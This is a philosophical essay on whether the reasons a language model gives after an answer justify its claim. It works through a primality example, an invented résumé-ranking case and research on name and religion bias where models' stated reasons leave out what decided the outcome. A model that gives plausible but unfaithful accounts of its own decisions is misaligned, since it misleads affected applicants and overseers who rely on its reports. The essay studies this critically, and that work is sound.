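# Whether the reasons a language model gives afterwards justify what it asserted

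## The question and two cases

To assert something is to claim that it is the case, such as that the last train leaves at nine or that a certain number is prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2021) gives this definition and adds that people assert things to share information, coordinate what they do and defend arguments. Many philosophers think that asserting something also puts the speaker under an obligation. On accounts like Robert Brandom's, the speaker must back the claim or withdraw it when somebody properly challenges it.

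Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce many sentences that look like assertions. If a user asks "Why?" after almost any answer, the model gives reasons that are usually fluent and often good. Yet experiments have shown that these reasons can differ from whatever led the model to its answer. It is therefore unclear whether they support the claim as a human speaker's reasons would, or only appear to.

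Two invented examples, case A and case B, recur throughout.

### Case A and case B

In case A, a user asks a language model whether 391 is prime. The model answers that it is not. The user asks why, and the model replies that 17 × 23 = 391. Anyone can check this, because 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and the sum is 391. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, so 391 is not prime.

The multiplication proves that 391 is composite, whatever went on inside the model. The computation may have amounted to trying small primes until one divided evenly, or the training text may have included a list of composite numbers with 391 on it. The model may even have guessed at first and found the factors only after the user asked. A guess of "composite" would probably have been right, since 67 of the 100 odd numbers between 300 and 500 are composite.

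In case B, a recruiter gives a model two résumés for a job as a warehouse manager. One, under the name Laura Bennett, lists eight years in the trade, all at one company. The other, under the name Daniel Hughes, lists five years spread over three companies. The model ranks Bennett first and gives her longer experience as the reason. A colleague then swaps the names and changes nothing else, including the order of the files. The model now ranks the five-year résumé first, under Bennett's name, and gives breadth of experience as the reason. Suppose the colleague repeats the test often enough to rule out chance, and the model ranks the résumé with Bennett's name first every time.

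Each reply cites a real merit. Eight years is longer than five, and length of service is relevant to the job. But length of service did not decide the ranking, because the ranking reversed when only the names were swapped. It may have played some part, since the name might not have been enough if the gap had been fifteen years to one. Still, each reply leaves out the names, which made the difference.

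Case B is simpler than real hiring experiments, in which changing the name shifts average outcomes but does not flip every decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when the prompt included realistic details such as a company's name and culture. The gaps favoured Black over White and female over male applicants, and the models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found some race and gender effects on hiring that the models' reasoning mostly did not mention. These effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, in the same directions.

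Other studies found different results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models matched versions of 2,484 résumés. Average salary estimates were 1 to 3% higher for the male versions, although some descriptive wording changed along with the names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no name bias in any of the four models they tested. So we can't assume that a given model behaves as in case B. The case requires only that a model could behave this way, and something similar has happened with loan applications. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a pair of applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first and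 as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second, and it did not mention religion as a factor in either.

### Two requests in one word

The user in case A and the recruiter in case B typed the same word, which can be a request for support or a request for an account. A request for support means "Why should I believe that?", and a good answer gives evidence that the claim is true. A request for an account means "Why did you say that?", and a good answer explains what led the speaker to make the claim.

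Whether "Why?" is a request for support or for an account of how the model reached its answer often depends on who is asking. A pupil checking homework wants support for the claim about 391, and the two factors provide it. An engineer who studies how models do arithmetic may type the same "Why?" and want an account, which "17 × 23 = 391" provides only if the model got there by factoring. In case B, a manager choosing between two people wants to know whether Bennett really is the better candidate, and the eight years are relevant but hardly conclusive evidence. Hughes, who lost out, wants to know what decided the ranking, and a true sentence about Bennett's eight years will mislead him.

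Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) draws a related distinction between why-questions that seek an explanation of a fact and those that seek grounds for believing a statement. Only someone asking for an explanation already takes the statement to be true. Hempel's explanations concern why the fact holds, but "Why?" can also ask why a speaker mentioned it. This third reading does little harm in case A, because the factors both explain why 391 is composite and prove that it is. Hempel held that every adequate explanation is also possible evidence in this way. But evidence need not explain anything, since a table of primes that jumps from 389 to 397 is excellent evidence that 391 is composite and does not show why.

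The word "because" is also ambiguous. It can introduce evidence for a claim, as in "The neighbours are away, because their lights have been off all week", or the cause of the fact claimed, as in "The neighbours are away because their daughter is getting married". A model may use "because" in either sense, and the grammar doesn't guarantee that the reason it gives describes how it reached its answer.

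Philosophers of assertion draw a similar distinction among challenges, which are questions or counter-claims that call on a speaker to back an assertion or withdraw it. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024) contrasts "What makes you think that?", which targets the speaker's grounds, with "Is that true?", which targets the claim itself, whatever the speaker's grounds. "Do you really know that?" targets both. The difference seldom causes trouble between people, because listeners presume that the evidence a speaker offers is the evidence that convinced the speaker, so one reply answers both challenges. That presumption fails in Case B.

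The request for an account is also the older of the two worries about automated decisions. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe Lucie, a fictional mortgage applicant whom a neural network gives a credit score of 550. The bank can only show her the network's structure, its training history and the numbers as they pass through it. Lucie wants to know what in her own history counted against her, whether it was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or perhaps the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. A language model in the same job would have immediately given her a readable paragraph about late payments, but she would have had no easy way to tell whether the late payments had mattered, which is the problem in case B.

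In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) try to define roughly the kind of explanation that would satisfy Lucie. Their definition draws on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. They argue that a good explanation also depends on what the person asking already believes. Swapping the names in case B tests such a counterfactual.

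### Grounds, faithfulness and plausibility

A ground is a reason on which the speaker actually bases the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry makes a parallel distinction about human action, between normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, and motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and which guide the agent in acting. Bennett's eight years are a normative reason for ranking her first, but they are a ground only if they guided the ranking.

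A post-hoc justification is a reason that a speaker gives after making a claim. The term often implies that the reason is an excuse, but this report uses it only to describe timing. The reply in case A is a post-hoc justification even if the model did reach its answer by factoring.

A model's explanation of its answer is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. The reply in case B is plausible but unfaithful about what decided the ranking. It is also consistent with the résumés and the decision. Such consistency is easier to check than faithfulness and easy to mistake for it. Roy and colleagues audit whether a model's stated reasons are consistent with the résumé and the screening rules, and they note that this does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

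### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of writing, then train it further towards the answers they want. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report the suggestion that this further training can give a model's sentences the function of being true or informative, where before they were only probable. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is working that comes before the final answer and that the model can use in writing it. The trace, too, is generated token by token, so Arcuschin and colleagues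 treat it as one more output to examine and do not assume that it records the computation. When a user types "Why?", the software adds the question to the text after the answer, and the model continues from there.

### Whether a model asserts anything

Talk of challenges and grounds makes sense only if someone can challenge a model's output. The working assumption here is that readers can assess the output as an assertion. They can ask whether it is true and what supports it, and they can judge the reply by the standards they would apply to a person's. Philosophers dispute this assumption, and some of their objections bear on what a model's reasons can achieve.

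A small part of what the assumption requires is fairly secure. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary conventional meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by them. That is enough for "391 is not prime" to be true, and for 17 × 23 to prove it. Williams and Bayne add an argument from behaviour. People expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, avoid blatantly contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. They observe that advanced chatbots meet all these expectations to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

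They propose an in-between category, "proto-assertion", rather than concluding that chatbots assert. They draw this category from the way the ability to assert develops. They raise four objections to treating the behaviour as assertion: chatbots may lack understanding, they may lack beliefs and intentions, they may be unable to keep track of other people's mental states, and the norms of assertion may not apply to them.

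The objection about norms is the most relevant here. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with, and that language models are not. Williams and Bayne quote Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer with a complaints button, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but the loss is not bad for it, so the complaints are not a sanction. If the same is true of chatbots, their duty to back their claims seems rather weak, since a model that fails to do so loses nothing it cares about.

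In a keynote lecture, Schlangen (2025) presented the argument that language models do not assert, because assertion requires personhood and they lack it. The slides also include the reverse argument, that anyone who accepts that assertion requires personhood and is sure that models assert must count them as persons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats a place in a practice of holding speakers to account as a status that people confer, rather than a capacity that a machine has or lacks.

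Others doubt that the name matters so much. Cappelen and Dever expect that philosophers can find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems by removing features peculiar to human speakers. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) proposes the label "quasi-assertion" for what a model without beliefs or intentions produces, and grants that lacking these attitudes does not by itself make quasi-assertion an inhuman form of communication.

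Both requests make sense on any of these views. Someone who thinks that models only quasi-assert can still ask for evidence that 391 is composite, or what put Bennett above Hughes. The views differ on who owes the answer. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, remarks that when a computer says no, people want to know why, and also who takes responsibility if the reasons are not good enough. Schlangen also doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. In case B, the recruiter who relied on the ranking, or the company that supplied the model, might therefore have to answer to Hughes.

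### Two answers to test

The reasons a model gives for an answer may be its grounds, meaning the considerations that led it to the answer and that it puts into words when asked. Or they may be new text about the same subject, composed because someone asked, with no special connection to how the model reached the answer. How much this difference matters depends on what a speaker must provide when challenged. On the support view, good reasons for the claim are enough, whatever led the speaker to it. On the own-grounds view, the speaker must give the grounds they actually had.

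Swapping the names shows that the reply in case B did not give the reason that decided the answer. Case A is less clear because the exchange would read the same whether the model had factored 391 at the start or only when the user asked why. A single reply can also combine a reason behind the answer with another point in the answer's favor that the model had not used.

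## What a speaker owes when a claim is challenged

Commitment accounts of assertion give the most detailed answers about what a speaker owes when challenged. On these accounts, to assert something is to commit oneself to its being true. Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, explains that this commitment is defined by the norms of a social practice rather than being a state of mind, and divides the accounts into two families. On liability accounts, the speaker accepts a penalty if the claim is false, while on dialectical norm accounts, the speaker takes on a duty to respond to challenges.

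### Why a penalty is not enough

The liability account comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who took the affidavit as a model for all assertion. People who sign an affidavit expose themselves to punishment if the statement is false. Peirce thought that everyday assertion carries a similar risk, although the penalty is unwritten. It is usually some loss of reputation for truthfulness. Marsili adds that a false claim can also damage a speaker's social standing or perceived moral character.

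Liability gives listeners some reason to take a speaker's word, because people don't usually risk a penalty for something they disbelieve. It also explains retraction, which ends the risk. Betting carries a similar risk, but Peirce distinguished the two by purpose. Someone who offers a bet wants the other party to take responsibility for the opposite claim, whereas someone who asserts a claim wants to give others a reason to believe it.

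Several of Peirce's readers have assumed that anyone who accepts the penalty also accepts a duty to give reasons. Shapiro doubts this. Suppose that a speaker has done some detective work and declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." If someone produces an apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the speaker must find a fault in it or eat the hat. But if someone only asks what points to Smith's guilt, the speaker could reply, "Just wait and you'll see." It is not clear that this reply breaks any obligation, or even that it makes the speaker less credible. Staking the hat on whether the claim is defensible, instead of whether it is true, doesn't create a duty to give reasons either, since the speaker can still tell the questioner to wait.

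Some readers will feel that the speaker does owe the questioner reasons. Shapiro suggests that this may be because staking a hat on Smith's guilt is one way of asserting it, or at least shows that the speaker is ready to assert it. The duty would then come from the assertion, not from staking the hat. Likewise, in case A, a company whose reputation suffers whenever its model makes a mistake has a motive to get 391 right, but that motive alone doesn't entitle the pupil to see the factors.

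It works better to explain the loss of trust as a result of the duty to answer challenges. If speakers have this duty, those who fail in it can expect other people to trust them less. Brandom describes accepting this penalty as a second responsibility that comes with the first, so a dialectical norm account can explain both.

### The duty in full

Shapiro's general statement of the dialectical norm has two clauses, one about the speaker's responsibility and the other about the speaker's authority. Under the clause on responsibility, a speaker who has made a claim and has not retracted it must respond to each appropriate challenge by doing one of the following:

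- citing some warrant for the truth of the claim, which means something that entitles a person to make it;
- neutralising the challenge, for example by showing that the challenger has no right to the objection;
- retracting the claim.

The clause on authority allows anyone who learns of the assertion to repeat it and, if challenged, to answer that the speaker said so. The speaker is then responsible for justifying the claim.

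Without this authority, a duty to defend a claim does not amount to an assertion. Shapiro adapts an example from the philosopher John MacFarlane, in which a spokesperson signs a contract to defend a client against a rumour. The spokesperson must now argue that the rumour is false, whoever objects. On MacFarlane's view, though, the spokesperson has not yet asserted that it is false. The authority seems to be missing, because nobody can cite the contract as a reason to disbelieve the rumour.

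A speaker who retracts a claim after a good objection, for example by saying "I take that back," has met the duty. From then on, nobody can hold the speaker to the claim or rely on it. But Shapiro notes that others may stop taking the word of speakers who make claims lightly and withdraw them whenever anyone objects.

### Default entitlement and three ways to vindicate a claim

Brandom calls the duty to justify a claim a "conditional task-responsibility". It is a task-responsibility because the speaker must do something to fulfil it, and conditional because the task arises only after a suitable challenge. Rudy Hiller (2016) examines the phrase at length in *Assertion, Justificatory Commitment, and Trust*.

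Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last train leaves at nine. She is now committed to the claim, meaning she is answerable for it. She also has entitlement, the standing to make the claim, which Brandom grants by default even though she has given Ben no evidence. Ben can plan his evening relying on her claim. If claims had no standing until someone supported them, each piece of support would be another claim that needed support, and nobody could rely on any claim.

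Carla now says that the last train leaves at ten. This challenges Ana's claim, because the two cannot both be true. On Brandom's account, Ana has to respond only if Carla is entitled to what she says, either by default or because she has already defended it. Carla is entitled by default here, but if she had just admitted to making up the time, she would not be, and Ana would not have to respond.

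Ana can vindicate her claim in three ways:

- She can give reasons, by asserting other things that she is entitled to assert and from which the claim follows. She might say that trains leave every hour on the hour until the station closes at half past nine.
- She can defer to another speaker, such as the clerk who told her.
- She can invoke her own reliability as an observer. Perhaps every night this week she has watched the nine o'clock train pull out and the staff lock up behind it.

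Ana can also neutralise the challenge, for example by pointing out that Carla is reading last year's timetable. As Shapiro reads Brandom, however, citing a warrant is enough for Ana to keep her claim, even if Carla is still unconvinced. Some formal debates are stricter and require a speaker to rebut every objection or concede.

If Ana neither backs the claim nor retracts it, she is still committed to it but no longer entitled to it. In a passage that Rudy Hiller quotes, Brandom writes that such a failure to back an assertion "voids its social significance as inferential warrant for further assertions". Ben can no longer defend his own plans by saying that Ana told him. If Ana fails often enough, people may stop accepting her word about other things too.

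Speakers can also be committed to more than they realise. Anyone who says that 391 is composite is committed to its having a prime divisor no greater than 19, because two numbers that multiply to 391 cannot both exceed its square root, which is a little under 20. Shapiro points out that speakers need not answer challenges to every such consequence. But the consequences still limit what else they are entitled to say. Someone who has called 391 composite cannot also claim, with entitlement, that no prime up to 19 divides it.

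### What counts as a challenge

For Brandom, a challenge has to be an assertion that conflicts with the original one. By that standard, the user in case A has not challenged the model, since asking "Why?" does not contradict its claim. The model would keep its default entitlement and owe no reply until somebody asserted that 391 is prime.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla favours a much wider notion of an appropriate challenge, which includes any request to justify an assertion. On this view, asking "Why?" is enough to trigger the speaker's duty, provided it is meant as a request for support.

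Ordinary conversation suggests that the wider notion is right. Marsili finds Brandom's version too restrictive. In Marsili's example, someone says that Prospero has brought some Prosecco. The question "How do you know?" creates a clear expectation that the speaker will give grounds, but it is less obvious that a flat "He did not" does. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, observes that "How do you know?" is normally a proper response to any assertion, even one that has nothing to do with the speaker. Turri's two-year-old daughter asked him how he knew when he said, on a drive to hospital, that they would arrive in ten minutes.

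Turri explains the question "How do you know?" differently from Brandom. He holds that people should assert only what they know, and that someone who asks the question is asking the speaker to demonstrate the authority that making a claim implies. That people ask it so easily is good evidence that it is a proper challenge, but does not show which theory correctly explains why.

Even on a wide notion of what a speaker owes, some challenges call for no reply. Marsili gives the example of a speaker who says "I am uttering a sentence". Asking whether that is true would be redundant, because the conversation has already settled it and the speaker has nothing more to show. In case A, it would be similarly redundant for a user who has checked the multiplication to ask again whether 391 is composite.

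Shapiro also allows for "Socratic" challenges, which show that a speaker's assertion conflicts with something else the speaker has asserted or conceded. The colleague in case B could make one by comparing the two rankings, which order the same résumés differently when only the names have changed. If both rankings count as the same speaker's claims, the model has to withdraw one of them or explain why a name should matter. Citing length of service would not meet this challenge, because it favours the same résumé both times. But the colleague can raise the challenge only after running the test, and a recruiter who sees a single ranking has no second one to compare it with.

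### Speakers who refuse to give reasons

People sometimes make claims and decline to defend them. MacFarlane imagines a speaker who admits he can't answer some very good objections but stands by his claim anyway. He still seems to be asserting something. Brandom calls cases like this "bare assertions" and regards them as parasitic on the normal practice, in which speakers accept the burden of justifying what they say. The practice can survive some bare assertions, but if speakers usually refused that burden, it would be hard to see what authority anyone's word could have.

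Rudy Hiller thinks that some cases refute Brandom's account, on which a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to justify it. In one, Albert tells his colleague Bernard that their company will cut jobs in a couple of weeks. When Bernard asks how he knows, Albert replies, "Sorry, I won't say more," and repeats the claim. Bernard knows that the last cuts were in finance and that the company alternates between finance and planning, so he infers that his own department, planning, is next. Brandom himself holds that an assertion licenses others to draw inferences from it. Rudy Hiller concludes that Albert has made an assertion while refusing to take on any duty to justify it.

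The result is different if a speaker says that the cat is on the mat and adds that there is no justification for saying so. Nobody could infer anything about the mat from that, and Rudy Hiller denies that it is an assertion. Rudy Hiller proposes an alternative, the trust account, on which people who assert something present themselves as trustworthy about it. They imply that they could justify the claim, but they do not commit themselves to doing so, even if asked.

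Rudy Hiller also doesn't think it helps to call Albert's claim a bare assertion. Someone who says "I promise to come" and adds that it depends on how they feel on the day has made no promise at all, rather than a bare one, because they have cancelled something that promising requires. By the same reasoning, either Albert has asserted nothing or assertion does not require a duty to justify.

Shapiro replies that the two cases differ. People who promise to do something plausibly have to present themselves as intending to do it, and they withdraw that when they talk about how they may feel. But people who assert something acquire a duty to justify it just by asserting it, whether or not they present themselves as taking on that duty. So Albert still has the duty even if he announces that he won't fulfill it, much as a tenant who announces that he won't pay the rent still owes it.

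Rudy Hiller anticipates a similar objection and answers that Bernard can see both that Albert has licensed an inference and that Albert has dodged the responsibility to justify it. But Albert can dodge a responsibility only if he has one. In a continuation of the dialogue, Albert even tells Bernard that he is perfectly entitled to demand a justification but will not get one. If Albert owes Bernard nothing, it is unclear what Bernard is entitled to. Shapiro's reading therefore fits the example better, although this shows only that the dialectical account can accommodate the case, not that the account is true.

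Philosophers also disagree about whether norms define assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports Herman Cappelen's argument that expectations of speakers vary so much between contexts that "assertion" fails to pick out a distinct type of act. It also reports Peter Pagin's point that players rarely disagree about the rules of their game, whereas theorists of assertion disagree a great deal about its norms. Much of this debate is about when it is correct to assert something, and none of it removes the everyday expectation that people will back their claims when asked, which is enough to raise the problem in cases A and B.

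Language models rarely behave like Albert, since they nearly always supply a reason. The nearest equivalent is a general notice beside the chat window saying that answers may contain mistakes and that users should check them. Rudy Hiller argues that adding "you can't trust me on that" to a claim cancels the assertion, but adding "don't trust me on that, go and see for yourself" does not. A notice that advises users to check looks more like the second. Shapiro similarly holds that speakers who advise others to give a claim no weight may still be asserting it, although their listeners then have less reason to rely on it. On either view, if models have a duty to answer "Why?" at all, such a notice would not remove it.

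### Case A as a series of moves

Suppose the user in case A has a worksheet that seems to list 391 as a prime. Suppose also, for the sake of the example, that a model can have commitments and entitlements. The table lists the model's claim, two things the user might say next, and five alternative replies to the worksheet.

| Move | Status of the model's claim | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The model claims that 391 is not prime. | Committed, and entitled by default | The user may repeat the claim and cite the model for it. |
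| The user asks "Why?" | Committed; still entitled by default on Brandom's notion, open to challenge on Rescorla's | The model owes a response only on Rescorla's notion. |
| The user objects that 391 is prime and cites the worksheet. | Committed, with entitlement in question on either notion | The model must cite a warrant, neutralise the objection or retract. |
| The model replies that 17 × 23 = 391. | Committed and entitled | The model has vindicated the claim by giving a reason. |
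| The model cites a published table of primes that goes from 389 straight to 397. | Committed, and entitled if the table is reliable | The model has deferred to whoever compiled the table. |
| The model points out that the worksheet only crosses out multiples of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. | Committed, and entitled by default again | The objection has lost its force, but the user has no new evidence that 391 is composite. |
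| The model retracts the claim. | Neither committed nor entitled | The model has met its duty, and the user may no longer cite it. |
| The model repeats the claim and gives no reason. | Committed but not entitled | The model has failed in its duty, and the user cannot defend the claim by citing it. |

A model can meet this duty without helping the user. Retracting the claim satisfies the norm as fully as giving the factors does, even though the claim was true and the user now has a wrong answer. The reply about the worksheet also satisfies the norm, but it gives a pupil no proof to write down. The table has no row for observation because people don't normally observe that a number is composite.

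### "Some warrant"

Nothing in the table depends on how the model arrived at its claim or on whether it found the factors before or after the user objected. This follows from Shapiro's wording of the duty, which requires "some warrant in support of the truth of the proposition".

Because Shapiro's norm refers to truth, it requires speakers to answer only requests for support. The philosopher Casey Johnson has objected that people can challenge questions and commands too, for instance by asking "What makes you ask?", so a duty to respond cannot be what sets assertion apart. Shapiro answers that nobody defends a question by citing evidence for the truth of what it asks. "What makes you ask?" is a request for an account of what prompted the question, and Shapiro's norm does not require a speaker to give that kind of account for an assertion. Hughes therefore cannot rely on the norm to find out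 what decided the ranking in case B. The recruiter can demand support for the claim that Bennett is the better candidate, and Bennett's eight years in the trade are at least some support.

The word "some" leaves open whose warrant it has to be. Speakers must be entitled to assert the reasons they give, so a model could not vindicate its claim with a multiplication it was not entitled to assert. But Shapiro's wording does not require speakers to have had the warrant in mind when they made the claim, or to have based the claim on it. Marsili similarly holds that a response to a challenge is satisfying to the extent that it shows the claim to be true. A model that guessed "composite" and worked out 17 × 23 only when the user asked why would meet both standards, even though it had not based the claim on those factors.

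## Whether the reasons given must be the reasons held

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students whose exceptional papers and exams give them strong evidence that they will get an A for the course. Anna believes this because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes so. Suppose each tells a friend "I'll get an A" and, when asked why, points to those results. Shapiro's norm, which requires only some warrant for the truth of the claim, treats the two replies alike. On the own-grounds view, only Anna has met the challenge, because Barry's results are not why he believes what he said.

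### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Anna's belief seems better than Barry's even though her evidence is no stronger. Epistemologists explain this by distinguishing propositional from doxastic justification. People have propositional justification for a claim when they have good enough reasons to believe it, even if they believe it for other reasons. They have doxastic justification when they also believe it for those good enough reasons. Anna has both kinds, while Barry has only propositional justification.

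*Why Justification Matters* defines the terms more exactly through critical reflection, in which people consider what they have justification to believe and revise their beliefs to fit. A person has propositional justification for a claim if, after ideal reflection, they would believe it on a basis they actually have. A belief has doxastic justification if it would survive ideal reflection on its actual basis. The actual basis matters because Barry's belief might survive only by changing its basis, if he looked through his results and began to believe the claim for a better reason.

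According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Not everything that causes a belief is a basis for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion made some groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why Jessie has these beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them. Bobby does have a reason, though a very bad one. If a friend challenged him, he could state it with complete candor and still give the friend no support for the belief. Any plausible view that requires speakers to give the reasons they actually hold must therefore also require those reasons to be good.

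### What makes a reason someone's own

On causal accounts of basing, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in the right way. Some versions require the reason to sustain the belief now. If sustaining is enough, Barry's results could become his ground after the friend asks, even though he first held the belief out of hope. Other versions count whatever first produced the belief, even if the person has forgotten it. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so on these versions they have a ground they can't give.

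It is hard to say what "the right way" is. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief that Sylvia is there helps to cause the belief that the leg hurts, but nobody would offer it as evidence. Ye proposes that a reason is the basis of a belief only if it causes the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. Kevin McCain proposes counting only direct causes. That excludes the belief about Sylvia, but it also excludes the early steps of a long argument, so a speaker who cited first premises would not be citing grounds.

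The best-known objection to causal accounts is Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer. Everyone believes that the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but correct line of reasoning, which he recognises as showing the same thing. But the murders are so grisly that he badly wants to think the killer of all eight victims has been found, and only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish. The reasoning neither produces nor sustains his belief, but Lehrer thinks it could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, and finds it intuitively wrong to say that the lawyer knows, or has a justified belief, if his belief rests on the cards alone.

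Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's case by also counting reasons that would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been absent. This seems to count too many reasons. Joseph Tolliver describes a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, knowing that each can be worked out from the other. Without the measurement, her belief about the period would have led her to the length, so on Swain's account the period seems to be one of her grounds for the length, even though she calculated the period from the length. The account might even imply that Barry has the same grounds as Anna, since his results could well have convinced him if he had been less hopeful.

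Doxastic accounts drop the causal requirement. They hold that a belief rests on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one for holding it. The lawyer believes this about his line of reasoning, so it counts as a basis. One difficulty is that young children seem to believe things for reasons without having any idea of what evidence is. Another is that people sometimes adopt beliefs about their reasons on bad authority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cult leader tells Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be odd to conclude that his belief about, say, the price of bread now rests on his belief in God. Keith Korcz combines the causal and doxastic approaches. On his view, a reason can be a basis either by causing the belief or through the person's awareness that it is a good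 reason, provided that this awareness comes from the reason and the belief themselves and not from someone like the cult leader.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further approaches. On a dispositional account, a person's belief rests on a reason if they would tend to revise the belief or give it up if they lost the reason. The other approach appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked.

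How demanding the own-grounds view is depends on which of these accounts it uses. A human recruiter might behave as the model does in case B and sincerely think that eight years in the trade is a good reason to rank Bennett first. On a causal account, the experience did not decide the ranking, although it may have contributed a little. On a simple doxastic account, the experience is still the recruiter's ground. And if grounds are whatever people would say when asked, almost any sincere reply gives the speaker's grounds, and the own-grounds view hardly differs from the support view. So the recruiter's reply can be faulted on the own-grounds view only if that view uses a causal or dispositional account.

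### Claims that come before their reasons

The clearest case for the support view comes from mathematics. Suppose a mathematician notices that 1 + 3 = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and announces that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A colleague asks why, and only then does she look for a proof. She finds that going from *n*² to (*n* + 1)² adds 2*n* + 1, which is the next odd number. The pattern holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1², so it holds for every *n*. The colleague has no reason to care that she announced the result after checking only three sums.

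A defender of the own-grounds view can accept this example. By the time the mathematician presents the proof, she probably believes the result because of it, so the ground she gives is one she now has. The superstitious lawyer is harder to accommodate, because his belief still depends on the cards and not on his reasoning. Suppose he tells the court that his client did not commit the eighth murder, and when the judge asks why, he sets out the reasoning and leaves out the cards. If the reasoning is sound, the court has everything it needs to conclude that the client is innocent of that murder. Goldman may be right that the lawyer doesn't know this. But whether the lawyer's belief is justified is a separate question from whether he has justified his claim to the court, which asked only for support for the claim.

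Researchers also defend claims without fully believing them. Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, describes Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford who asserted in print, with several co-authors, that dogs were domesticated twice. Larson went on defending the claim, but when a journalist asked how confident Larson was, the answer was "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10." Fleisher doesn't think Larson did anything wrong. Experts at the edge of a field disagree, many successful past theories turned out to be false, and the evidence often fits more than one theory. So if researchers asserted only the theories they could rationally believe, they would assert very few.

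Fleisher's explanation is that researchers endorse their theories. Someone who endorses a theory is disposed to assert it, accepts an obligation to defend it and shapes their research around it. They also think it could be true and aim to help inquiry succeed. Evidence for the theory is a reason to endorse it, but so are considerations that aren't evidence, such as that the theory is easy to test or that the field is converging on a rival too early. These considerations are irrelevant to belief, so it may be rational to endorse a theory because it needs a defender, but not to believe it for that reason.

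So the reasons researchers give for a claim may not fully explain why they make it. Someone in Larson's position might cite ancient DNA when challenged, even though they would not have said outright that dogs were domesticated twice unless they also thought the theory deserved a hearing. Their reply would give the support requested but omit part of why they made the claim. This is still far from Barry's case, because Larson's confidence of seven out of ten presumably rests on the evidence that Larson cites. Fleisher's example shows that speakers can properly defend a claim they don't fully believe, but not that they can do so with reasons that have no influence on them.

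Fleisher also limits how far this tolerance goes. An imaginary biologist called Gerry argues as follows:

1. If testing fossil DNA gives a certain result, dogs were domesticated twice.
2. I ran the test, and it gave that result.
3. So dogs were domesticated twice.

Gerry merely endorses the first and third claims, and she makes them so that colleagues will argue with them. Fleisher calls this the advocacy role of assertion. The second claim has an evidential role, because her colleagues will add it to their shared information and use it in their own work, so she needs much better support for it. Fleisher explains the difference by the question each claim answers. Claims about which theory is right are meant to promote useful disagreement, while reports of results are meant to add evidence, and these two goals set different standards within one conversation.

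Gerry's colleagues can check her argument from the result to the theory themselves. But unless they repeat the experiment, they have to take her word for the result. If she had reported it because she hoped for it, they would have been wrong to rely on her, even if she could later point to another laboratory that happened to get the same result.

### Relying on the speaker

Gerry's report shows why someone might care about a speaker's own grounds. If her results had been poor, Anna would not have said she would get an A, so her saying it is some evidence that they were good. Barry would have said the same whatever his results were. Once he shows the friend his results, they support his claim as well as Anna's support hers, but the fact that he made the claim adds no evidence. The friend also has reason to trust Anna more next time, since her prediction will probably depend on evidence, while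 Barry's may depend on what he wants.

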